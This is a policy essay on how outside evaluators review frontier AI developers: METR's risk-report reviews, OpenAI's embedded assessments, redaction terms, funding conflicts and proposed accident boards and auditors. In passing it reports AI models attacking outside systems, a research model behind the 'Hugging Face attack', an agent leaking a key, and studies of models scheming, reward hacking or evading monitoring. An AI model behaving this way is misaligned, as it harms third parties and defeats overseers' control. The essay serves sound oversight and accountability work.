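Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. Readers of a summary cannot find such a mistake, and even one can change the conclusion. Suppose a developer asks 20 employees whether a model could do a junior researcher's job, and 19 say no while one leaves the question blank. If the developer reports that all 20 said no, it may be miscounting the one employee who has found a way to make the model do the job, whose well-founded yes would outweigh the 19 noes.

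METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR's finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate matters more for judging the company's decisions than its agreement with the conclusion, since Anthropic could not have used the later evidence when it released the model.

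This time METR published two versions of its review. The original covers the report as METR received it, and the updated one allows for changes METR expected Anthropic to make before publication. METR recommended that readers use the original and promised a further review if the final changes affected its opinion. METR's list of posts includes no further review of that section, as one would expect if Anthropic made the changes, but this does not prove that it did. Other evaluators should also publish both versions, because this solves the problem with the October 2025 review by letting readers see the weak argument as well as the repair.

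Reviews of written reports also come late. METR published its review of the February report in May, and its reviews of the August report in October and November. For most of that time, the public had only Anthropic's account. The developer also decides which claims to include, and a reviewer may not think to ask about a problem the report leaves out.

### Why evaluators want to work inside

Evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. In September 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (covertly working against their developers), argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do serious damage inside a company long before release. The danger depends as much on the company's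 monitoring and procedures as on the model, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

The Hugging Face case supports the first of these arguments well, because an evaluator that tested only finished products would never have seen the research model behind most of the attack.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. This resembles a risk-report review, except that the evaluator can gather its own evidence instead of relying on what the developer chose to write down. The paper also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

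### Three weeks at OpenAI

Evaluators had already tried short versions of this. In March 2026, METR reported that a staff member had spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI hosted a similar exercise with one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research. It ran from July 21 to August 11, so it overlapped with the Hugging Face investigation.

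The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms of the review. The two researchers could use internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. They found several weaknesses in the monitoring and described them in a 61-page report for OpenAI. By agreement, the public received only a broad summary, and OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose whether OpenAI had redacted anything.

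It was reasonable to keep the full report private, because an account of gaps in a monitoring system could help someone exploit them. But a sentence saying that OpenAI had removed two passages from the summary would not help an attacker. Without it, readers cannot tell whether the summary is what the evaluators wanted to say or what remained after OpenAI edited it. In the Hugging Face investigation, which involved the same three organisations during the same summer, METR could at least state whether it thought anything important was missing. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

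OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The summary came out on October 22, ten weeks after the exercise ended, and described the system as it stood on or before July 21. OpenAI had been expanding the system in the meantime, so readers had only its word about the current version. An agreement could allow the evaluators to return for a few days, repeat the tests that had succeeded, and publish whether they still succeed.

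### The pledges of September

According to thezvi, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on September 12 by promising to do the same. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) gives Altman's wording as "employee-like access". The companies also made promises about publication. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters. Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence".

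These promises left most of the difficult points to later contracts. Employee access could mean a new engineer's or a head of research's, and probably neither can open every file in a large company. A right to publish "key findings" does not necessarily include the right to publish the evidence readers would need to believe them.

OpenAI soon set out its own conditions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported on September 22 that the company had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication. This is ordinary good practice for a security weakness, but it is harder to justify for a finding about how a model behaves, unless outsiders could exploit the behaviour.

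Evaluators set out their own conditions in a public letter, asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers had signed it by the time of Reuters' report. At the end of September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its four safety measures included independent evaluation, but it did not specify how to carry that out.

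Anthropic named Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In early October, the company was still deciding what evaluators could see and how they would report. Anthropic was also giving employee-level access to a team of six METR researchers, according to comments from security specialists that Global Security Mag published on October 16. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the METR arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs welcomed it but said that six people could not audit a frontier AI company and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He compared them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks.

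Krell's objection is strong if anyone treats METR's findings as approval of Anthropic as a whole. METR's Hugging Face team was half that size and could not read all the analysis of one attack. A team of six could still test a few well-defined claims thoroughly, so long as it reports which parts of the company it did not examine.

### The dispute over editorial control

Within a month of the pledges, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Its account of the talks came mainly from two anonymous sources, who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as recently as October 5. The companies worried that reports could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators' staff could take what they learned to rivals. One proposal would have company employees observe the evaluators at work. Another would bar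 a person embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately characterise all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides established a working relationship. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by October 8.

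OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It told Reuters that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

Neither reply flatly contradicts the unnamed sources. Anthropic disputed the description of "all" its discussions but confirmed that it wanted to approve some reports. It explained that new reviewers need time to learn how its models work. That is a good reason to let Anthropic comment on drafts, but it does not justify a right of approval, because Anthropic can publish its own reply if an evaluator ignores a correct comment. The public also has most reason to worry about a new firm, which has not yet shown that it will publish findings a developer dislikes.

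OpenAI's reply leaves room for a great deal of control, because a developer that decides what counts as confidential has little need to approve the rest of a report. Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluator could not publish confidential information in its reports without the developer's consent. Technology companies often impose such terms, which do little harm to a supplier that does not want to publish. But an evaluator's evidence consists largely of confidential information, so the same clause could leave it free to state a conclusion but not to publish the evidence needed to support it.

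The statement that evaluators can disclose major redactions is also hard to reconcile with the monitoring pilot, in which METR and Redwood could not disclose them independently. OpenAI may have treated the pilot as an exception, or changed its practice afterwards.

Having employees watch the evaluators would protect secrets, but it would also show OpenAI or Anthropic which files the evaluators were looking at, and staff would probably say less with a colleague in the room. A ban on individual evaluators working for two companies at once does less harm, because a large evaluator can send different people to each.

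### The terms Apollo accepted

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo's agreement shows in some detail how the two sides divided control. As Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains, a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months. It will look for subversion, which means a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment or control mechanisms or those of its successors. Apollo will assess four claims, which thezvi quotes from OpenAI's announcement and which amount to the following:

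1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

Claim 3 depends heavily on claim 4. If a model can undermine its controls without any sign of this in its reasoning, a clean set of records is much weaker evidence that it never did. Apollo plans to publish one report on claim 1 and a second on the other three, so readers should at least be able to judge claims 3 and 4 together.

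UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that OpenAI will provide relevant code and datasets, along with records of reinforcement learning runs that include the rewards and any available reasoning. Apollo can also query intermediate versions of models, which lets it study how a tendency developed during training. The access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information because sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely because they could be unfavourable.

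**Redaction.** OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information from the reports, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It can also publish the conditions and limits of its work, including questions it could not assess.

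The word "simply" leaves a difficulty, because a damaging finding will often contain real secrets. Suppose Apollo found that a particular reward had taught a model to evade monitoring. The details of the reward might be both valuable to a competitor and embarrassing to OpenAI, and nobody could prove which reason had led OpenAI to ask for their removal. Apollo could still publish the conclusion and say that the supporting evidence was missing. The sources also differ on how much power OpenAI has over redactions. Apollo wrote that OpenAI may "request" them. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that OpenAI will be able to limit which supporting evidence becomes public, which sounds more like a right than a request.

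Infobae adds that a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will have access to the full reports and can speak to the evaluators directly. The people who oversee OpenAI's managers would therefore have access to any findings the managers withhold from the public.

Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

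An employee might tell an embedded evaluator that a monitoring system was off for a week in March. If the evaluator finds a gap in that week's logs, it has confirmed the fact itself and no longer needs the employee's statement, although the developer may still ask it to redact the details. If it has no access to the logs, it asks the developer for an attestation. The developer may confirm the statement, perhaps correcting something the employee misremembered. If the developer declines, the evaluator can write only that it asked for an attestation relevant to claim 3, did not get one, and is less confident in its conclusion.

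This rule protects the developer from gossip and discourages it from refusing too often, because readers will notice the refusals. But to request the attestation, the evaluator has to tell the developer what it has heard, and the developer may be able to work out who said it. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names, so the list of possible sources could be short. Evaluators could reduce the risk by requesting attestations on many points at once, including some that no employee has raised.

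The table compares four arrangements whose redaction rules are known in some detail. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is there for comparison.

| Arrangement | Access | Duration | Who may redact | Can the evaluator disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's pilot risk report (2025) | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers and interviews | Several rounds of drafts | Anthropic, in its own report | Yes. METR assessed them publicly |
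| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack (2026) | Transcripts, message board and nine researchers, but not the main model | Six days on site | OpenAI | Yes, in agreed wording or through the summary statement |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring (2026) | Internal code, documents and some staff, on OpenAI's devices | Three weeks | OpenAI | No |
| Apollo at OpenAI (announced 2026) | Code, data, training records, intermediate models and approved staff, for agreed claims | Four months | OpenAI, for confidential information | Yes, with their effect on its conclusions |

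Apollo has a broader right to disclose redactions than METR had in either of the other OpenAI cases, because Apollo can also explain what readers lose as a result. This right will not be tested in practice until Apollo publishes a report that OpenAI has redacted.

### METR, Transluce and Goodfire

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, and can set its own priorities within that run. In passages quoted by thezvi, OpenAI says METR will be able to sample from intermediate versions of the model and read records of training, evaluation and monitoring. This is a considerable improvement on the Hugging Face investigation, in which METR could not run the main model at all. But OpenAI did not list conversations with staff, which helped METR in August, as part of this access.

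OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work is "less expansive" than the broad assessment of misalignment METR had proposed in October. OpenAI and METR had also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but not yet on its scope.

Transluce will spend six weeks on site, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It will examine how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in a task to earn the reward). The pilot checks the tests rather than the model, and is the closest of the four to the reviews of cyber scores that an outsider might want. If the tests are poor at detecting deception, good results on them are weak evidence that a model is not deceptive, even if OpenAI reports them accurately.

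Transluce will not be able to publish results about internal-only models, according to thezvi. This removes one of the main advantages of working inside OpenAI. Under a similar rule, METR might have been unable to publish most of what it found in the Hugging Face investigation, because the main attacker was an internal model. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would also cover how test results affect decisions to release a model.

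Goodfire specialises in interpretability and will use its tools to monitor training runs and help correct unwanted behaviour. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of them. thezvi thought this looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI, which is a fair description. Goodfire's work may do more to make the models safer than any of the published reports, but helping a developer fix its models is different from reporting independently on whether its claims are true.

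### Does this amount to employee-level access?

Many safety researchers said it did not. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

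Restrictions on access to staff are probably more serious than restrictions on access to files. Evaluators can request a document only if they know or suspect that it exists, and employees can tell them what to look for. METR heard from employees about the models' wider use of message boards, although the agreed scope did not cover it. Employees cannot easily report a problem privately if the company must join the conversation first.

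OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to more employees and can request statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving "deep access" to the tools and models most important for assessing key safety claims. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what assessors may receive, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers.

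That list describes far more access than most outside evaluators have had, and it would be reasonable for a first trial if Altman had not promised more. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes a practical definition of employee-level access from METR's October proposal, under which evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. An OpenAI employee studying subversion could talk to colleagues without prior approval and read at least some of their messages, so Apollo's terms fall short of the pledge even by this modest definition.

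Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, went further and objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate, and that the terms differ greatly between them. The first criticism is right about scope, but the headline goes too far in Apollo's case, because Apollo can publish unfavourable conclusions and list the questions it was unable to answer. Terms can reasonably differ, since a team that reads training records needs different access from one that studies activations, but the differences make it harder for readers to notice when one assessor has accepted a restriction that another refused.

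thezvi welcomed the agreements but read them as a retreat, partly because OpenAI cited its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The omission alone is weak evidence, and the terms themselves support the criticism better. He also observed that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce's planned second assessment would come closest, because it would examine how OpenAI uses its test results before a release.

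Some of the sharpest criticism came from three former OpenAI safety researchers who had been closely involved with the report on Hugging Face. They argued that the arrangements would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently fired all three, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, employees who remember them may be reluctant to tell an embedded evaluator anything that OpenAI has not clearly authorised. OpenAI could reduce that fear by giving staff a written list of what they may share with assessors and promising not to punish honest mistakes about borderline cases.

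## Who chooses, pays and oversees the evaluator

OpenAI chose the four organisations it announced in November 2026, and it can choose different ones next time. An evaluator depends on the developer for its next invitation, even if it has good publication terms. It usually also depends on the developer for computing power, and sometimes for income.

### How an honest review can lean

An evaluator can favour a developer without writing anything false. It can put off investigating an awkward lead until a later project, or put a finding in an appendix instead of the summary. It can also write that it found no evidence of concealment when it had no means of looking for any.

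A developer's choice of evaluator can mislead readers even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators use different methods, and each has an even chance of finding a serious fault in a particular test. A developer that commissions all five in private and publishes only the most favourable review has a 97 per cent chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of publishing one that reports no serious fault. The chance is lower if the five tend to notice the same faults. A developer that already knows the evaluators can save money by hiring only the one it expects to be mildest. Medical researchers reduce a similar problem by registering trials before they start. A developer could likewise announce each review when it commissions it, so that readers could tell if one was never published.

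The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, treats selecting evaluators mainly as a technical matter. Its report on outside assessments describes developers engaging assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals". This aim is sensible, but the developer decides what is meaningful and may see little use in a test that could delay a release.

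METR acknowledged feeling pressure when drafting its Hugging Face report, both over its own access and because it worried that developers would stop calling in any outsiders. An evaluator can therefore soften a report for public-spirited reasons, and changing who funds it would not remove that motive. Legally requiring developers to accept reviews would do more, because they could no longer respond to a harsh report by refusing the next review.

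Until such a duty exists, there is a serious case for restraint, because an accusatory report might lead other developers to handle their next incident with their own staff.

METR's recent experience suggests that evaluators have more room to be frank than this argument implies. In May, METR (2026) told Anthropic that the company's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In August, METR published an unflattering account of OpenAI's agents. Both companies signed new agreements with METR within the next three months. But both were under heavy public pressure at the time, and a developer with a less conspicuous problem might react differently. A developer can also penalise an evaluator while continuing to work with it, by agreeing to a narrower review than the evaluator proposed.

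The case for restraint justifies a courteous tone and a chance for the developer to correct errors, but not leaving out a finding. An evaluator could make frankness less risky by agreeing at the start to do several reviews, on terms that prevent the developer from cancelling later ones because it disliked the first.

### Money, credits and access

METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. Donations provide most of its income, but it refuses them from employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept free computing credits from the companies and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* says METR gets the credits "in exchange for helping to test their models", which sounds closer to payment than METR's own description.

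Credits are a weaker inducement than cash because METR cannot pay salaries with them, and with enough donations it could buy access to public models itself. But donations cannot buy an unreleased model, or one with its safeguards removed, if the developer refuses to provide it. METR therefore depends on developers more for access than for money, and its no-payment policy addresses only the dependence on money.

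Donors can have interests too. UK AISI is one of METR's donors, and METR has a contract to assist the European AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees the most capable models, so METR would be an awkward choice to investigate either. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* points out that several other donors have close links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement to which Anthropic's leaders have personal ties, although they say they are not part of it. Xataka does not claim that Anthropic's leaders fund METR. Shared acquaintances do not show that METR is biased, and its criticism of Anthropic's reports is some evidence that it is not. Still, an evaluator and a developer from the same circle may share assumptions that neither thinks to test.

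Apollo Research takes the opposite view on payment. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should earn a fair market rate until better mechanisms exist. Apollo refuses work whose payment depends on the result, and excludes staff from evaluating a company in which they have a financial interest. These rules prevent a developer from paying for a particular verdict, but the developer can still give its next contract to another evaluator.

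Anthropic will pay Accenture, Faculty's owner, directly for its embedded evaluation. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that an embedded evaluator should not have other significant business with the developer it assesses. Accenture does not meet that standard, and a hostile report could put the larger partnership at risk even if the evaluation fee were small. Anthropic has acknowledged that funding standards are unsettled and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

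| Arrangement | What the developer provides | What the evaluator could lose after a harsh review |
|---|---|---|
| METR's policy | Access and free credits | Future access |
| Apollo Research's general policy | Access and a market-rate fee | Future access and fees |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Access and a fee, alongside a joint business | Future access, fees and part of the joint business |
| An evaluator that a public body assigns and pays | Access that the law requires | Little, unless the developer can influence the public body |

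An experiment with pollution audits suggests that the last arrangement would make a difference. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the firms that audited them. For some of the factories, Esther Duflo and three other economists instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

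The economists changed several things at once, so the result does not show how much the payment alone mattered. Pollution is also easier to measure again than an AI agent's motives. But a second evaluator could do a similar check for AI by rereading a random sample of the transcripts the first had read.

### When the evaluator built the test

Irregular had good reason to investigate the incidents in the environments it built for Anthropic, and it was well placed to explain how the network came to be open and to close the gap quickly. But an investigation also has to establish how much of the fault was Irregular's, and Irregular has a commercial interest in that finding because the developers who will read it are its customers.

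Suppose a vendor had built the museum task and left the gap in its network. The vendor might truthfully report that the network met the agreed specification, because the specification did not mention outgoing connections. An outside reviewer would ask who wrote the specification, whether anyone tested the isolation before the first run, and whether the vendor had used the same settings for other customers. The vendor has a strong reason not to raise the last question itself, since the answer could reveal incidents at other customers.

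A reviewer should therefore treat Irregular's own account as evidence from a witness. The reviewer should obtain it, along with the configuration files and their change history, and compare it with the transcripts. Anthropic was not a neutral judge of Irregular's work either, because a fault in the environment made its models look less culpable. The two companies had opposite interests on this point, so a fact both accept deserves more trust than a fact only one of them reports.

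The Frontier Model Forum lists three functions of third-party assessment: confirming the developer's work, testing the model by independent methods, and "supplementation", in which an outside firm designs specialised tests or adds capacity. All three are useful, but a firm that supplements a developer's testing has helped to produce the result, and the term "third-party assessment" can hide this. If a developer states that third parties assessed its model, readers need to know which of the three functions they performed.

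### Thirty-five people

METR had about 35 employees when its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that it was struggling to hire researchers. She blamed a shortage of talent rather than money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, and by August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That would pay all 35 employees the top advertised salary for about four years.

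The objection that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company also applies to METR's whole staff of 35. According to METR's *Updates*, it published four evaluations and reviews between late September and early November, including one of Claude Opus 5.5, while continuing its work at Anthropic. That is impressive for a staff of that size, but each new review presumably takes time from the others.

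Relying so heavily on METR has another drawback. If its methods share a blind spot, every developer it reviews will benefit from the same mistake. Few other organisations have the access and skill to repeat METR's work and catch the mistake.

Many of the people with the right skills work for developers. Barnes had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Xataka mentions recent arrivals at METR from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Former employees know which records exist and which answers to distrust. They may also be reviewing the work of friends, or hope to return to a well-paid job. A compulsory gap between working for a developer and evaluating one would reduce this conflict but make hiring even harder. Barring people only from reviews of their former employer would rule out fewer candidates, but it would not address the conflict of someone who hopes to work for the company under review.

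### Keeping the transcripts safe

Attackers have already targeted an evaluator. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. The first began in March, when a researcher ran agents on a personal cloud server whose login check silently failed. An attacker asked one of the agents for the key it used to call a developer's models, and the agent revealed it. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to spend about $600,000 in credits.

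METR missed the theft partly because its own evaluations often use enormous amounts of compute. The credits were also free, so there was no bill to draw attention to the usage and no natural limit on it. The key gave access only to public models, and METR found no sign that the attacker had got further.

The second incident is more relevant to transcripts. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems, apparently hoping to gain access to frontier models. At around the same time, a fault in METR's public transcript viewer made it possible to query unpublished evaluation data. METR had mistakenly put some data from sensitive models in the database, which was supposed to hold nothing sensitive. An independent researcher found and reported the fault. The attackers had touched the same part of the system in passing, but METR saw no evidence that they had discovered the fault or read anything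 private.

That conclusion rests on METR's own investigation, with help from security consultants it hired. METR also showed its account to several AI companies before publication and made minor changes to the wording. Developers similarly choose their outside experts and let interested parties comment. METR's arrangement seems reasonable for a near miss, but if someone had stolen a developer's confidential transcripts, METR would have needed an investigator it had not chosen.

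METR already had some useful protections. In February, it described how its evaluation platform lets researchers view only the transcripts of models they are authorised to see (METR, 2026). After the incidents, it also hired a security lead, increased its logging and separated its public website from its internal systems.

Developers can fairly cite such incidents when they insist that evaluators work on company devices. But a developer that holds all the evidence can more easily watch the evaluators or cut off their access. An agreement could keep the most dangerous material on the developer's premises and let the evaluator take away its notes, the hashes of the transcripts and a redacted copy.

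### Government institutes

A government institute does not need a developer's fee. It can also employ people with security clearances, which may help it judge how close a model's abilities come to those of real attackers. UK AISI and CAISI have years of experience with cyber evaluations.

Both government institutes have tested unreleased models under voluntary agreements, so a developer can refuse them access, just as it can refuse METR. Governments also want AI companies to invest in their countries and supply their armed forces, and ministers can change an institute's priorities or budget.

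An institute can also be involved in an incident itself. After Mythos 5 attacked an open-source project during a UK AISI test, UK AISI was no better placed than Irregular to judge whether its own precautions had been adequate. Another government's institute, or an accident investigator that runs no cyber evaluations, could review those precautions.

### An accident board for AI

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which Congress funds, investigates aircraft accidents whether or not the airline agrees. It can subpoena records and take possession of wreckage and flight recorders. The airline and the manufacturer usually help gather the facts because they know the aircraft best, but the Board alone does the final analysis and decides the probable cause. It cannot fine anyone or enforce its recommendations.

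Cockpit voice recordings raise a similar problem to evaluation transcripts. They may contain private conversation and a crew's last words, and US law forbids the Board from releasing them. The Board can publish a written transcript of the parts it considers relevant. The important difference from METR's report is that the Board, not the airline, decides what is relevant.

A similar board for AI could have set the dates of the Hugging Face investigation itself and ordered OpenAI to keep the main model available for supervised experiments. It could also have asked about training, which OpenAI's terms excluded. But these powers would have been of little use without a duty to report incidents. Aircraft accidents are usually obvious, but two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure had not noticed the intrusions. The board would also need a threshold for opening an investigation,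 since it could not investigate every attempt by a model to cheat on a task.

Recruiting investigators might be the hardest part. The board would compete with METR and the developers for the same people, probably while paying government salaries. For each investigation, it could borrow experts from evaluators, as long as those experts had not worked on the test or model being investigated.

Lawmakers disagree about whether the aim should be to learn from incidents or to hold developers liable for them. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that at a hearing on September 30, Senator Josh Hawley wanted AI developers to face the same product liability as other manufacturers, while METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for more public information about capabilities, safeguards and incidents. In his opening statement, Painter also stressed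 that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter, 2026).

If developers are liable for harm, a victim who sues can ask the court to order the disclosure of transcripts. But a developer that expects a lawsuit has a reason to tell investigators as little as possible. In aviation, US law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, though victims can still sue using other evidence. The same rule could apply to an AI board.

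### Accredited auditors and levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed proposal for a private alternative in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They argue that publishing more information cannot by itself create well-founded trust, because many details are legitimately secret and need an expert to interpret them. They also doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise or move fast enough. They propose a market of for-profit and nonprofit auditors with deep access to confidential information, who would check a developer's claims and judge its practices against outside standards.

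The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. The last column below illustrates the levels for a reported cyber score and is not part of the proposal.

| Level | Description by Brundage and colleagues | How it might apply to a cyber score |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The peak of current practice, and a starting point for frontier AI in general | The auditor recalculates the score from transcripts that the developer collected |
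| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the company. A near-term goal for leading developers | The auditor also compares the number of runs with scheduling records and invoices, and interviews staff |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and a wider scope. Not yet feasible | The auditor takes records directly from the developer's systems and tests whether anyone could have altered them |
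| AAL-4 | Rules out materially significant deception by the company. Not yet feasible | The auditor can exclude the possibility that the developer forged the transcripts and the logs together |

The levels would help readers distinguish between the very different kinds of work now called "independently reviewed". But each level combines depth of access with breadth of audit, so a deep but narrow investigation is hard to place. In the Hugging Face case, for example, METR saw a great deal of raw evidence but did not examine OpenAI as a company. Separate ratings for access and scope would describe such work better.

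Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period when they move between auditing and industry. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, and they want audit conclusions to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

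The paper proposes overseeing auditors through an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more in a year from consulting for the company than from auditing it. The same law barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors. Companies still pay their auditors. Under comparable rules, Accenture would probably have had to choose between evaluating Anthropic and doing business with it.

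Accreditation could come too early. The Frontier Model Forum points out that frontier capability evaluations have no technical standards and that few organisations are qualified to do them. An accreditor might therefore certify that an auditor follows a procedure without knowing whether the procedure finds faults. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". An accreditor could reduce this risk by giving candidates transcripts with planted faults and accrediting those who find enough of them.

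Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the paper, and all three organizations could benefit from a larger market for evaluation. This is a reason to have governments, victims and independent critics help write the standards, though it does not make the paper's arguments wrong. According to the paper, being listed as an author does not imply agreement with every claim.

A common standard would be useful because evaluators now set their own conflict-of-interest rules. METR and Apollo both publish policies, but they disagree about whether an evaluator should take a developer's money. The open letter adds a rule on other business with the developer. An evaluator that breaks its own policy may lose its reputation, but no outside body can withdraw its right to practise.

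### What the law secures

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to evaluate those models, document adversarial testing and report serious incidents. It does not require the tester to be independent. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand documents and other information it needs to check compliance, which could include transcripts. Under Article 92, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can ask for access to the model and its source code. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine providers that do not comply.

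Under the Act, a regulator and the experts it chooses can therefore obtain transcripts, but other evaluators have no right to them. The Act might not have covered the main evidence in the Hugging Face case, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market. OpenAI described the main attacker as a research model not meant for production.

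The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, is more specific. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator despite looking early enough. The second exception matters because evaluators are scarce, and a developer that made little effort to find one could blame the shortage.

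The code also requires signatories to give the AI Office at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if it asks. For an agent, a sample can be the record of a run. Five samples are enough to reveal a fault that affects most runs, but even if all five are clean, up to 45 per cent of runs could have a fault, at 95 per cent confidence. The AI Office's right to ask for more, which the public does not have, therefore matters more than the initial five.

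California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk. It does not require developers to use outside evaluators or to show anyone a transcript.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 focused on the reviewers. SB 813, in its original form, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and offered developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. Such a body could refuse to certify a developer that withheld its transcripts, but developers willing to forgo the protection could ignore the body. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. A register could help a developer or a victim find an auditor, but it would not entitle the auditor to records.

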